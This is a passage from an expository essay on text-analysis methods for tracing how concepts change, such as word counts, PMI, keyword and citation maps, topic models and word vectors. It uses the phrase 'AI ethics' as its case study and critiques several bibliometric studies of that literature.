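# Measuring how the meaning of concepts changes over decades: text-analysis methods and the case of "AI ethics"

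## Words, senses and concepts: what can be said to change

The computational study of conceptual change uses large collections of dated text, called corpora, to trace how the meaning of an idea shifts over years or decades. Linguists, historians and sociologists of science all do this work, with methods that range from counting words to comparing single sentences using a language model. They usually divide a corpus into time slices, such as decades, to compare the writing of different periods.

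"AI ethics" is a useful test case for these methods because the phrase is new, its users disagree about what it covers, and it overlaps with two competing terms, "AI safety" and "alignment" (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend). Anyone who claims that the meaning of "AI ethics" has changed must first specify what kind of thing has changed, which is less obvious than it seems.

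### Words and senses

*Survey of computational approaches to lexical semantic change detection* (Tahmasebi, Borin and Jatowt, 2021) distinguishes a form, which is the spoken, written or signed expression, from its sense, which is the information speakers conventionally connect with it. A dictionary definition is an attempt to describe a sense. One form can have several senses, which linguists call polysemy. "Bank", for example, can mean a financial institution or a shallow stretch of sea or river floor. Two forms can also share one sense, as "adrenaline" and "epinephrine" do.

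Word forms are easy to find because a computer can search for a string of letters, but Tahmasebi and colleagues call senses "notoriously difficult to isolate". They suspect that no language has a single correct set of senses, partly because some lexicographers ("lumpers") merge neighbouring uses that others ("splitters") keep apart. Researchers who count senses therefore have to justify the list they use.

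The term "concept" has an even less settled definition. Roughly, a concept is the idea that a word expresses, so several words can express one concept and one word can express several. Tahmasebi and colleagues use the term sparingly because different authors define it very differently while writing as if everyone agreed.

A word can have several meanings and an idea can have several names, so a study can start from either the word or the idea. Semasiology is the study of what a given word means, and onomasiology is the study of which expressions people use for a given idea. An ordinary dictionary is semasiological, while Roget's Thesaurus is onomasiological. *History of Concepts* (Hampsher-Monk, Tilmans and van Vree, 1998) uses "liberty" as an example. A semasiologist collects the word's meanings, while an onomasiologist collects all the expressions that people could use for the idea.

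A study can start from a word or from an idea, and the choice affects what it will miss. Most studies of semantic change start from the word. A search for "Stalingrad" finds little about the same city in the years when it was called Tsaritsyn or Volgograd, and a search for "AI ethics" misses an article about biased hiring software if its author never used the phrase. Starting from the idea avoids this problem, but the researcher must then decide in advance what the idea is and which expressions name it, and that may be what is in dispute.

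### Kinds of change

A sense can widen, as "dog" did when it went from meaning one kind of dog to meaning any dog. It can also narrow, as "hound" did when it went from meaning any dog to meaning a particular kind. A word can become more positive ("nice" once meant foolish) or more negative ("awful" once meant awe-inspiring). It can gain a sense, as "mouse" did with the computer device, or lose one, as "gay" has more or less lost the sense "cheerful".

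Changes that make a word's meaning more positive or negative are hard to pin down. Linguists distinguish a word's denotation, its neutral information content, from its connotation, the attitude it conveys. "Thrifty" and "stingy" have much the same denotation but quite different connotations. A word could therefore become an insult while still referring to exactly the same people. The linguist Andreas Blank, who drew up an influential classification of semantic change, thought such changes should not be listed as a type at all, because he did not believe that anyone could identify them objectively.

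For a phrase like "AI ethics", the change to watch for is probably a subtler one, a shift in which sense dominates. "Broadcast" used to mean scattering seed. Radio gave it a second sense, and outside farming hardly anyone now uses the older one. Linguists write this change as A > A+b > a+B > B, where the letters stand for the two senses and a capital marks the dominant one. According to Tahmasebi and colleagues, linguists assume an intermediate stage with both senses even where no record of it survives. During that stage some people use the word one way, some the other, and many do both, so a researcher can measure the proportion of uses that have each sense.

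### Conceptual history and its warning

Historians studied such shifts by hand well before computers could help. Conceptual history, in German *Begriffsgeschichte*, studies how key concepts acquired, kept and lost meanings. Its best-known practitioner, Reinhart Koselleck, edited an eight-volume dictionary of political and social concepts, *Geschichtliche Grundbegriffe*, with Otto Brunner and Werner Conze. It began to appear in 1972, and some of its entries are more than a hundred pages long. The editors wanted to know how German speakers had registered the passage from a society of legal orders to the modern world, especially between 1750 and 1850.

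Koselleck (1979) demonstrates the method, which is slow reading, in *Begriffsgeschichte and Social History* by analysing one sentence from a memorandum of 1807. In it, the Prussian statesman Hardenberg proposed to give the citizens of all *Stände* their places according to "classes". *Stand*, a person's legal order in the old society, was a centuries-old term with many shades of meaning. "Citizen" (*Staatsbürger*) was a new word and pointed to a constitution that did not yet exist. "Class" overlapped with *Stand*, but Prussian officials were coming to define it by economic and administrative criteria. A word count would record how often each term occurs, but it would not show that Hardenberg was using the newer terms to attack the old one.

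Jordheim's *Conceptual History* explains how Koselleck distinguished concepts from ordinary words. A word may have several meanings, but the context settles which one applies. A concept, such as "democracy", holds many meanings at once, and people keep fighting over it because none of them can do without it. Koselleck therefore held that words have exact definitions while "concepts can only be interpreted". He also held that concepts are both indicators and factors of historical change, meaning that they are evidence of it and help bring it about. Until the late eighteenth century, for instance, people could speak of "progresses", in the plural, in medicine or art. Then "progress" became a singular that stood for the advance of mankind as a whole, and people could quarrel politically over its direction.

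A word can stay the same while the concept it expresses changes, which can mislead anyone working from a corpus. In a chapter in Hampsher-Monk and colleagues' volume, Koselleck follows "marriage" through three stages. Well into the eighteenth century, theologians interpreted it as an indissoluble institution that God had ordained chiefly for the propagation of the human race. The Prussian General Legal Code then gave it a new contractual basis and allowed divorce. By 1820 the Brockhaus encyclopedia was celebrating the "love-marriage", which rested on the moral self-realization of two people who love each other, with children no longer the primary aim. Koselleck adds that this history doesn't show how actual marriages went, since either a concept or the reality it describes can change first. Economic constraints remained in force, and people had married for love before anyone had a concept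 for it.

Tahmasebi and colleagues object in a footnote that the "concepts" of conceptual historians seem to be simply words, which would make their work a kind of etymology. The objection has some merit, and Jordheim too calls conceptual history, at the most basic level, the history of words. But the founders of the German project refused to tie a concept to any single word. They wanted to study *Herrschaft* (lordship, rule) within its semantic field, alongside the German words for power, force, authority and state.

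Zichert and Simons (2026), in *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts*, take the middle position that concepts are "bound to words, but they are not reducible to them". In the sciences, much of a concept's meaning can lie outside words, in diagrams, formulae and instruments. Digitization usually removes the diagrams and formulae, and the instruments were never in the text. On this view, a measurement of words is evidence about a concept, but the researcher must still justify the inference from one to the other.

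### How context makes meaning measurable

Tahmasebi and colleagues describe meaning as essentially in the minds of language users, so it cannot be observed directly in a corpus. A corpus does show the contexts in which people use words. The distributional hypothesis links context to meaning by assuming that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. The linguist J. R. Firth expressed this idea in 1957 as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Apart from plain frequency counts, nearly every automatic method for studying semantic change depends on this assumption.

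The simplest method is to count neighbouring words. A researcher takes every occurrence of a word in one time slice and counts the words that appear within, say, five places on either side, then does the same for a later slice. If the neighbours of "AI ethics" were once mostly "robot", "moral" and "agent" and are later mostly "bias", "privacy" and "fairness", the two counts will differ, and a computer can calculate by how much. More recent methods represent a word as a list of numbers, called a word vector, which condenses the same sort of information about context.

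Inferring a word's meaning from the words that appear near it is useful because it turns a question about minds into arithmetic that other people can repeat, but the assumption behind it has known gaps. "Hot" and "cold" appear near very similar sets of words, yet they have opposite meanings. A more serious problem for studies of change is that the words around a term change whenever its users move on to a new subject, whether or not they mean anything new by the term.

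### Three research traditions

One of the three lines of work that now address this problem grew out of the mapping of scientific literature, according to Zichert and Simons. In 1973 Henry Small began to count how often later authors cite the same two publications together. He later argued that much-cited papers act as "concept symbols", shorthand for the idea or method that a research community associates with them. In the 1980s Michel Callon and colleagues applied a similar approach to keywords that occur together. Later researchers added topic models, statistical methods that group words which tend to occur in the same documents. Such maps are good at showing how a field is organized but weaker at capturing meaning, because they treat a paper or keyword as a fixed stand-in for a concept, which tends to hide competing senses.

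Digital conceptual historians took up Koselleck's questions using digitized newspapers and books. At first they counted which words occur together, and later they used word vectors. They worry openly about the gap between word and concept, and they treat polysemy as a central problem. Zichert and Simons report that some use vectors only to find passages that deserve close reading.

Computational linguists developed methods for detecting semantic change automatically. Tahmasebi and colleagues date the first computational models to 2008. Researchers in this field aim to formalize change and compare methods on shared test sets, and they mostly leave historical interpretation aside. Much of the toolkit comes from their work, including the move from static vectors, which give a word one representation for all its uses in a time period, to contextual vectors, which give each occurrence its own.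 Contextual vectors allow a researcher to separate any senses of "AI ethics" that a static vector would blend.

Historians have been borrowing these tools and have had to add the interpretation that the linguists left out. Zichert and Simons point out that a frequency curve or a shift between vectors is rarely a historical claim on its own. Historians have to decide what the pattern is evidence for and rule out other explanations.

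### The case of "AI ethics"

The phrase "AI ethics" is ambiguous partly because it puts two nouns side by side without showing how they relate. It can mean ethics for AI, ethics among the people who build AI, or ethics about what AI does. There is a body of discussion on each.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* covers three candidate senses of "AI ethics": machine conduct, professional conduct and harm from deployed systems. Where it treats AI systems as subjects, it discusses how machines themselves should behave, a field that philosophers call machine ethics. Under policy, it discusses the conduct of professionals and suggests a code of ethics for AI engineers like the ones that doctors have. Where it treats AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use, it covers harms that deployed systems can do to people, through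 issues such as privacy, manipulation, opacity and bias.

These three are only candidates. The same entry includes the prospect of a future superintelligence, which other writers would file under "AI safety" and which does not fit easily into any of the three. The entry also counts a problem as AI ethics only if we do not readily know what the right thing to do is, a stricter test than most newspapers would apply. By that test, job loss caused by AI is not in itself an ethical problem, though whether it is permissible in given circumstances may be.

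The meaning of "AI" has also changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people used the term broadly from about 1950 to 1975. It then fell into disrepute and narrowed, so that researchers often did not apply it to machine learning or natural language processing. Since about 2010 it has broadened again, sometimes to cover almost all of computer science. The meaning of "AI ethics" could therefore have broadened even if nobody's views on ethics changed.

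A difference between two time slices could have at least three explanations, which readers of such studies regularly confuse.

One sense of a term may become more frequent simply because people use the term more. Suppose the early part of a corpus has 100 uses of "AI ethics", of which 70 concern machine conduct, 20 professional conduct and 10 harm from deployed systems. If the later part has 2,000 uses in the same proportions, a graph of the uses concerning harm would climb from 10 to 200, although their share would still be 10%.

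People may also be talking about different cases. Writers concerned with harm might discuss credit scoring in one decade and chatbots in the next. The words around the phrase would change, and a method that relies on context would register a large shift, even though "harm that deployed systems do to people" describes both decades equally well. It is hard to say how far this can go before the meaning itself has changed. Tahmasebi and colleagues concede that the line is blurry and give the example of the telephone, once a device for conveying speech over a distance and now increasingly a personal device for photographs, scheduling and texting. One rough test is whether an earlier speaker, told about the new case, would have accepted the old word for it. This can't be tested directly in a corpus, but definitions and disputes from the earlier period sometimes come close to settling it.

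The remaining possibility is that the meaning has changed. If the 2,000 later uses divide into 400, 400 and 1,200, machine conduct has fallen from 70 percent of uses to 20 percent, and harm has risen from 10 percent to 60 percent. This is the step from A+b to a+B. Uses about machine conduct still grew almost sixfold, from 70 to 400, so it may be that nobody abandoned the older sense. Zichert and Simons count a shift in the dominant meaning as semantic change. For a contested phrase, that convention seems more useful than requiring a sense to appear or vanish, because newcomers will pick up the dominant sense.

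Even then, usage across a corpus can shift because different people are writing. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite the literary scholar Ted Underwood, who found that women fell from almost half of the writers of English-language fiction in the mid-nineteenth century to less than a quarter in the mid-twentieth, and that men's books consistently underrepresented women. Words for describing female characters could shift markedly in such a corpus even if every novelist kept using them as before. Similarly, if philosophers wrote most of the early texts on AI ethics and policy staff wrote most of the later ones, that change alone could move the shares from 70 percent to 20.

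## Evidence from counted words, keywords and topics

Two time slices of a corpus can look different because a term is mentioned more often, because it is applied to new cases, or because its meaning has changed. Counting is the oldest way to compare time slices and the easiest to check, since anyone with the same corpus can repeat the count. Much of the quantitative work on "AI ethics" consists of counting title words, the keywords that authors attach to their papers, or words that a statistical model has sorted into topics.

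### Counts and shares

The basic measure is relative frequency, the share of texts in a time slice that mention a term. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 papers in an early slice mention "AI ethics", and 2,000 of the 200,000 papers in a later one do. The count has grown a hundredfold, but the share has grown only fivefold, from 0.2 percent to 1 percent, because people published twenty times as many papers overall.

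A share also depends on whether the researcher searches titles or full texts. A paper with "ethics" in its title is probably about ethics, but a mention in the full text may be a passing remark or the name of a committee. Searching only titles reduces false matches but misses many relevant papers.

### Ethics words in the titles of AI papers

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, counted title words in 110,108 papers, 59,352 from conferences and 50,756 from journals. The counts are dated, since they stop in 2017, but they show how much such a study depends on its word list. The list had 28 ethics-related words, including "ethics", "moral", "privacy", "unemployment" and "racist". For each conference or journal, Prates and colleagues divided the number of matches by the number of papers.

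Prates and colleagues found very few matches. In 2017 the titles at AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences, contained 8 and 9 matches, or about one for every hundred papers. The machine learning conferences NIPS and ICML had 3 each, and the robotics conferences ICRA and IROS had 1 between them. They saw growing interest at AAAI and IJCAI and no clear trend at the other four. They also counted words for established and fashionable AI subjects, such as "reasoning" and "deep learning", which were far more common. The boom in deep learning after 2010 brought no comparable rise in ethics words.

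With numbers this small, a few papers can create or erase an apparent trend. AAAI's matches doubled from 6 in 2008 to 12 in 2016, but the conference also grew, so the rate was 0.017 matches per paper in both years. Among these years, the rate was highest in 2011, at 0.019.

To check whether titles were a fair sample, Prates and colleagues looked at papers whose abstracts they also had. An ethics word in an abstract also appeared in the title 11.53 percent of the time, compared with 8.71 percent for the other keywords. Counting titles therefore slightly overstates the attention given to ethics relative to other subjects, which supports their conclusion that ethics got little attention. By the same figures, titles miss nearly nine in ten of the ethics words in abstracts.

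The results depend on the word list. It includes "secure" and "security", which often appear in papers about protecting computer systems, and "fool", "fooled" and "fooling", which machine learning researchers use for inputs designed to make a system misclassify something. Prates and colleagues started with a longer list but dropped "control" and "social" because they brought in too many unrelated papers. In robotics, "control" usually referred to control systems, and "social" was generally part of "social networks". They then removed by hand the remaining matches whose context had nothing to do with ethics. This was sensible, but it means that the final numbers reflect their judgement of what counts as ethics as well as automated word matching.

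Dropping "control" also removed a word relevant to whether humans can keep control of advanced AI, a central concern of what many now call AI safety. The list omits "safety", "fairness" and "transparency", although Prates and colleagues name the last two as ethical concerns elsewhere in the paper. A 2017 paper with "fairness" in its title would have counted only if the title also contained a listed word. The choice of words may therefore explain some of the apparent lack of attention to ethics at NIPS and ICML.

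One set of numbers looks wrong. Prates and colleagues write that matches in computing journals reached 0.08 per paper, but their yearly table shows far higher rates for a group of AI journals published by the engineers' association IEEE. The rate for that group was 0.32 in 1992, or roughly one match for every three papers. These journals cover subjects such as neural networks, fuzzy systems and speech processing, and it is hard to believe that a third of their titles concerned ethics. The matches may include unrelated uses of a word such as "law", but Prates and colleagues don't explain the high rates.

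Later researchers have had the same trouble with word lists. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) describes a count of ethics terms in papers from the four leading computer security conferences. The researchers used groups of related terms instead of single keywords to reduce false matches, and tried to build similar lists for two kinds of security research. They still concluded that the results depended on the quality of the lists. They kept only the count of ethics mentions, which they used to motivate the study, and relied on interviews and conference documents for much of the rest.

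### Which words keep company

A rising share gives no hint of what people mean by a phrase. For that a researcher has to look at the words around it, and the obvious first step, counting which words occur most often in the same texts, mostly turns up words that are common everywhere. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

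PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here P(x) and P(y) are the shares of texts that contain word x and word y, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both. A PMI of 0 means the two words appear together as often as they would by chance. Each additional point doubles that frequency.

In the invented later slice, 2,000 of 200,000 papers mention "AI ethics". Suppose half of all papers mention "data" and 5 percent mention "fairness". By chance, 1,000 of the "AI ethics" papers should contain "data" and 100 should contain "fairness". If the actual counts are 1,000 and 800, "data" appears in more of these papers, but only as often as expected, so its PMI is log₂ 1, or 0. "Fairness" appears eight times as often as expected, so its PMI is log₂ 8, or 3.

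PMI is unreliable for rare words. If a misprint occurs in only one of the 10,000 papers in the early slice, and that paper is one of the 20 that mention "AI ethics", the expected number of joint occurrences is 0.002 and the actual number is 1. The ratio is therefore 500 and the PMI is almost 9, so the misprint would appear much more strongly associated with "AI ethics" than "fairness" is. Researchers can avoid this by ignoring words below a minimum count, but a new sense is also rare when it first appears, so a high threshold can cause them to miss the start of the change they are looking for.

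Of the counting methods, comparing PMI across time slices comes closest to measuring meaning. If the PMI between "AI ethics" and "robot" fell from 3 to 0 while the PMI between "AI ethics" and "fairness" rose from 0 to 3, the words used around the phrase would clearly have changed. But PMI pools every use of the phrase, so high scores for both words could come from one group of writers who discuss robots and fairness together, or from two separate groups who use "AI ethics" in different senses.

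### Maps of keywords and citations

Co-word analysis extends the same idea to a whole field. The researcher collects the keywords that authors give their papers and counts how many papers list each pair. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the next steps. Each keyword becomes a point in a network, and a line joins two keywords that occur in the same paper, weighted in proportion to the number of such papers. An algorithm then looks for clusters of points with many links to each other and few to the rest. *Human-Centered AI and Autonomy in Robotics* (2025) treats each cluster as a research theme and follows the clusters from period to period on an "evolution map".

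Co-citation maps do the same with works that later authors cite together. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review, uses co-citation to find schools of thought and keywords to find themes. It adds that such methods offer no insight into the thematic content of the articles, and supplements them with a reading of the most cited works.

*Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Qiu, Cheng and Huang, 2025) maps co-cited authors using 6,084 articles from the Web of Science database. Among the twenty most cited authors, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose best-known book is about superintelligence, has the highest centrality (0.81), a measure of how far an author connects groups of authors that would otherwise be separate. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who writes on AI governance, has nearly twice as many citations (479 against 245) but a centrality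 of 0.48. Bostrom's score does not establish that superintelligence is central to AI ethics, because people also cite him to disagree or to say that their own subject is something else, and a co-citation map treats all of these citations alike.

Qiu and colleagues' keyword map is also hard to read as a map of concepts. "Ethical AI" is in a cluster with medical ethics and decision making. "Artificial intelligence ethics" is in another, with mental health and sustainable development, and "AI ethics" helps to label a third, with autonomous vehicles and youth. Most readers would consider these phrases near-synonyms, but the software separated them because authors who prefer one phrase also tend to choose different accompanying keywords. It also counted "artificial intelligence", "ai" and "artificial intelligence (ai)" as three keywords. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that synonyms and words with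 several meanings can affect keyword analysis.

### Phases of AI ethics research

Gao, Haverly and colleagues (2024), in *AI Ethics*, used keyword counts from the Scopus database for 2004 to 2023 to divide the history of AI ethics into three phases. The keyword "AI ethics" first appeared in 2008, was still rare in 2014, with one occurrence, and rose to 148 occurrences in 2022. The researchers propose an incubation phase up to 2013, a phase of "making AI human-like machines" from 2014 to 2019, and a phase of "making AI human-centric machines" from 2020.

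The evidence for the last two phases is when keywords came into use. "Accountability", "explainable", "fairness", "trust" and "transparency" appeared between 2014 and 2019, "bias" in 2020, and "discrimination", "diversity" and "opacity" in 2021. Gao and colleagues interpret the earlier words as attributes of an ethical human that researchers wanted to give machines, and the later ones as concerned with protection against harm.

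That reading seems strained, because a fair system is roughly one that does not discriminate, and a transparent system is one that is not opaque. The later keywords are mostly opposites of the earlier ones, so the change could be in tone or in which keywords are fashionable. It could also be a real shift from building good machines to limiting bad ones, but a list of dated keywords is not enough to tell which.

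Qiu and colleagues divide the same history into two other sets of periods. The first, based on the number of publications, consists of modest growth from 2000 to 2014, acceleration from 2015 to 2019 and a high level since 2020. The second, based on keyword "bursts" (sudden rises in a word's frequency, detected by an algorithm), consists of a formative stage from 2015 to 2017, a transition from 2018 to 2021 and a recent surge in 2022 and 2023.

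The two teams also date the same words differently, so their papers give different answers to when AI ethics turned to accountability. Gao and colleagues find "accountability" and "transparency" typical of 2014 to 2019, while Qiu and colleagues find that both words burst in 2022 and 2023, together with "algorithmic bias". Gao and colleagues name "machine ethics" as one of the fields where the discussion took place before 2014, but Qiu and colleagues date that term's burst to 2017 to 2022. The teams may both have counted correctly, because a word can come into regular use in one year and surge several years later, and they searched different databases for different strings.

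### What the search string decides

Before counting keywords, a bibliometric researcher selects the papers for the corpus with a search string. Gao and colleagues used two such strings. For their account of the field's origins, they used one that matched any of ten phrases, including "AI ethics", "machine ethics", "information ethics", "robot ethics", "ethics of technology" and "artificial moral agent". It returned 2,457 usable articles.

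Using this string means assuming that people who wrote about information ethics in 2005 and people who wrote about AI ethics in 2020 were contributing to one subject, which did not yet have its name in 2005. That may be right, but a historian would want to ask whether it is. In the terms of the previous section, this is an onomasiological choice, which starts from an idea and collects the expressions for it. The early papers are in the corpus because Gao and colleagues decided in advance that they belonged there, so the "incubation" of AI ethics from 2004 to 2013 is partly a consequence of the search. Someone who thought that AI ethics was a new concept that later absorbed some of its neighbours would have used a different string and found a new concept emerging instead of an incubation.

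The choice of search phrases is also somewhat arbitrary. Gao and colleagues name computer ethics as a field where early discussion took place, but "computer ethics" isn't among their ten phrases. "AI safety" and "alignment" are also missing, although "friendly AI", an older term for advanced AI that would be benevolent towards people, was a prominent keyword in 2004.

They also plotted the competing labels separately, and "AI ethics" became much more common than the others. This result still holds because it is about word use and doesn't depend on whether the labels ever referred to the same thing.

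Other teams have selected papers differently. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and privacy of artificial intelligence*, included papers on "big data" as well as AI and combined these terms with fourteen others, including words beginning with "crimin". Tararina, Gorshkova and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society*, ran the largest recent search of this kind, querying Web of Science and Scopus in March 2025.

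| Study | Database and years | What a paper had to contain | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, origins | Scopus, 2004–2023 | Any of ten phrases, such as "AI ethics" or "information ethics" | 2,457 |
| Gao and colleagues, phases | Scopus, 2004–2023 | "AI ethics" or its long form, or "artificial intelligence" with "ethics" or "ethical" | 759 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Web of Science, to October 2020 | "Artificial intelligence" or "big data", with one of fourteen terms on ethics, crime, liability and the like | 4,375 |
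| Qiu and colleagues | Web of Science, 2015–2025 | A word beginning "intelligen" after "artificial", with one beginning "ethic" | 6,084 |
| Tararina and colleagues | Web of Science and Scopus, 2020–March 2025 | "AI", its long form or "chatbot", with a word beginning "ethic" or "moral" or a phrase about social effects | 10,500 and 9,860 |

Some studies use much smaller corpora. *Bibliometric insights into artificial intelligence's ethical and social dynamics* (Korobkova, Masalimova and colleagues, 2025) covers 234 Scopus publications from 2014 to 2024. Korobkova also co-wrote the 2026 study, whose corpus on much the same subject is about forty times as large. *AI Ethics in Real Life* covers 282 Scopus papers from 2009 to 2025.

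These researchers used different search strings, but they all found that the literature has grown fast. Zhang and colleagues found a sudden rise after 2016, and Tararina and colleagues found that the yearly number of papers roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024 in both databases. These are raw counts, however, and AI research as a whole was growing too. Dividing each year's count by the number of AI papers published that year would show how much of the rise reflects greater attention to ethics within the field.

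The studies agree much less about what the literature contains, partly because their searches differed. Zhang and colleagues identified a community of topics around "criminals", which emerged in 2014, and the *Russian Journal of Criminology* was among their most productive sources. Because they had searched for words beginning with "crimin", these results are weak evidence about AI ethics. They left out "privacy" because it would have brought in many technical papers on cybersecurity, while Prates and colleagues included both "privacy" and "security". Both decisions are defensible, but they lead to different descriptions of the field.

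Tararina and colleagues placed AI and ethics at the centre of the field, with "ChatGPT" and "generative AI" as important newer themes. "Machine ethics" was in or near the part of their Scopus map for emerging or declining themes, and they suggest that interest may be moving from philosophical debate to governance. This fits Gao and colleagues' broad account, in which machine ethics belongs to the early years, but fits less well with a burst of "machine ethics" lasting until 2022.

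Tararina and colleagues found four clusters of keywords in Web of Science and two in Scopus. One of the Scopus clusters was full of terms such as "female", "male", "aged" and "diagnosis". They also found that "human" and "article" were highly central in the Scopus network, and took this as a sign that this literature is more concerned with interaction between humans and AI. Database indexing seems a likelier explanation, because "article", "female" and "aged" look like labels that a database attaches to medical papers, and "human" is probably another.

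Some of the papers in this corpus are probably not about ethics. X. X. Zhu has the highest h-index (the largest number h such that h of an author's papers have at least h citations each) in the Web of Science half, ahead of Floridi. This is almost certainly the satellite-data specialist at the Technical University of Munich whose biography appears in *Multi-Label Guided Soft Contrastive Learning for Efficient Earth Observation Pretraining* (2024). Zhu directs a laboratory called "Artificial Intelligence for Earth Observation: Reasoning, Uncertainties, Ethics and Beyond". Another remote-sensing paper, *Opening the Black-Box* (2024), lists the German research ministry's funding of Zhu's work through that laboratory in its acknowledgements. If the search covered acknowledgements, the laboratory's name alone would have matched both halves of the query.

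A surname may have caused a similar mistake, because a search for words that begin with "moral" would also match the name "Moral-García". S. Moral-García and J. Abellán stand out in the study's network of collaborating authors, and the University of Granada, where they work, ranks fourth among institutions in Web of Science. *A Cost-Sensitive Imprecise Credal Decision Tree based on Nonparametric Predictive Inference*, which they wrote with colleagues, is about a classification algorithm.

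The medical journal *BMJ Open* ranks third by number of papers in the Web of Science half of the study, and second in the corpus of Qiu and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that some of its abstracts have a section headed "Ethics and dissemination". For example, *Artificial intelligence (AI) for paediatric fracture detection* (Shelmerdine, Pauling and colleagues, 2024) is a plan for testing whether software helps clinicians spot broken bones in children. Under that heading, its abstract records that a research ethics committee approved the study. A search for "artificial intelligence" and "ethic" would find this paper, although it is not about AI ethics.

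Tararina and colleagues listed a focus on the ethical or social effects of AI among their criteria for inclusion. But they analysed exactly as many papers as were left after they removed duplicates, so this criterion seems to have excluded nothing. Prates and colleagues' list had faults, but they looked at their matches and threw out the irrelevant ones. Tararina and colleagues could have estimated how much of their corpus was off the subject by reading as few as a hundred randomly chosen papers. Other researchers have tried using a language model to judge each paper, but they too must first define what they are looking for.

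### Topic models and the dispute over them

Topic models do not need hand-made word lists. The researcher chooses the number of topics, and the model groups words that tend to appear in the same texts. The best-known version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary.

Topic modeling relies on a deliberately unrealistic account of how documents are written. To produce each word, an imaginary author picks a topic according to the document's mixture of topics, then picks a word according to that topic's probabilities. Word order plays no part. *EC994 Topic Modeling 1* (2026), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with three documents, one drawn entirely from a first topic, one entirely from a second, and one from both equally. To fit the model, a computer takes the words in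 real documents and searches for the topics and mixtures most likely to have produced them, assuming the model is true.

In symbols, the probability of finding word w in document d is a weighted average over the topics k:

P(w | d) = Σₖ P(w | k) × P(k | d)

Suppose "robot", "moral" and "agent" have high probabilities in one topic, and "bias", "privacy" and "fairness" in another. If "trust" has a probability of 0.02 in the first topic and 0.05 in the second, its probability in a paper that is 70 percent first topic and 30 percent second is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.029. The computer adjusts the word probabilities and each paper's topic shares until they fit the corpus well. A researcher then looks at the most probable words in each topic, gives it a name such as "machine ethics" and plots its share of the corpus over time. Researchers have applied this method to tweets, ethics charters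 and company texts about AI, as well as to research papers.

According to Zichert and Simons, it "remains contested" whether a named topic can be treated as a concept and its curve as the concept's history. They consider topic models useful for exploring a corpus and dividing it into periods, but point out that the topics can change substantially with the model's settings and the way the researcher prepares the text. This makes it hard to know whether a topic reflects a stable idea or is an artefact of the set-up.

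Shadrova (2021) goes much further in *Topic models do not model topics*, objecting to the weak connection between these models and linguistic concepts, and to the way researchers build arguments on the results. *Expanding the interpretation of the topic model towards pragmatics*, which itself uses topic models, cites her for the charge that apophenia, the habit of seeing patterns in noise, and confirmation bias affect such research uncontrollably. The paper describes its own position as less dismissive, but it broadly accepts the direction of her criticism and calls for much more thought about what the method can do.

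Naming topics is an obvious weak point. *Words Alone* describes an experiment that replaces words with geographical points, so that each "topic" can be drawn on a map to show what it covers. The top few points were a poor guide to the whole topic. The same thing can happen unnoticed with words, because a person who sees "bias", "fairness", "data" and "risk" will readily think of an idea that unites them.

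The standard topic model gives each topic one set of word probabilities for the entire corpus. *Words Alone* warns that a graph of a topic's frequency over time can therefore hide dramatic differences in the words that documents from different periods use. This matters especially to a researcher who wants to know whether a concept has changed, because the model holds the concept's vocabulary fixed. Dynamic topic models let the probabilities change from one time slice to the next, but someone must still decide whether a topic with largely new words is a changed version of the old concept or a different concept.

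Shadrova's title is an overstatement, since topics often do correspond to recognizable subjects. But a subject need not match a single sense of "AI ethics". A topic about self-driving cars could combine papers on how a car should choose between two collisions, which concern machine conduct, with papers on people killed by such cars, which concern harm from deployed systems. The model might also split the harm sense into separate topics for hospitals, schools and hiring, because those papers share little vocabulary. If the hospital topic then grew, a graph would show a change in "AI ethics" even if each sense had stayed the same.

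### How far counts can go

Counts are good evidence of how much attention a topic gets if the researcher divides them by a sensible total and checks what the search returned. On that basis, it is safe to say that "AI ethics" has become a far more common label than its older competitors. Counts are also fair evidence of which words appear alongside a term. The growth of "bias" and "generative AI" among the keywords is probably real, although the exact dates of the phases are unreliable.

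Counts alone cannot show whether a phrase has changed its meaning. If "bias" replaced "robot" as the word most strongly associated with "AI ethics", the PMI scores and the keyword map could look the same whether existing users had changed what they meant or new kinds of authors had joined them. An article that attacks "AI ethics" as public relations also adds as much to the count as one that defends it. To tell such cases apart, a researcher has to read the passages behind the numbers and see who wrote them and for what purpose they used the phrase.

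## Evidence from word vectors compared between periods

A PMI score measures how strongly a phrase is associated with one other word. The list of PMI scores between "AI ethics" and every word in the vocabulary is a simple word vector that describes the phrase's context. Comparing such vectors between time slices can reveal unexpected changes in context, because the researcher does not have to choose words like "robot" or "fairness" in advance. According to Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova (2026) in *DHPLT*, this was the mainstream way to detect semantic change until about 2021 or 2022, and many researchers still use it because it is simple and needs little computing power.

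### Learning a vector from contexts

A list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary is very long and mostly zeros, since most pairs of words never occur near each other. Researchers therefore compress it to a few hundred numbers. One technique is singular value decomposition (SVD), which replaces many overlapping columns of a table with fewer combined ones. A more popular choice is word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns short vectors directly from running text.

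Word2vec slides a window along each sentence. Wevers and Koolen (2020), in *Digital begriffsgeschichte*, give the example of "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog". With a window of one word on either side, the program has to predict "brown" and "jumped" from "fox". Every word starts with a random vector, and the program keeps adjusting the numbers so that the true neighbours become more probable. In the most common version, called skip-gram, the probability of finding context word c near word w is proportional to

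exp(w · c)

Here w and c are the two words' vectors, and w · c is their dot product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. An exact probability would require a sum over the whole vocabulary, so for each true neighbour the program instead draws a few random words and lowers their dot products with w.

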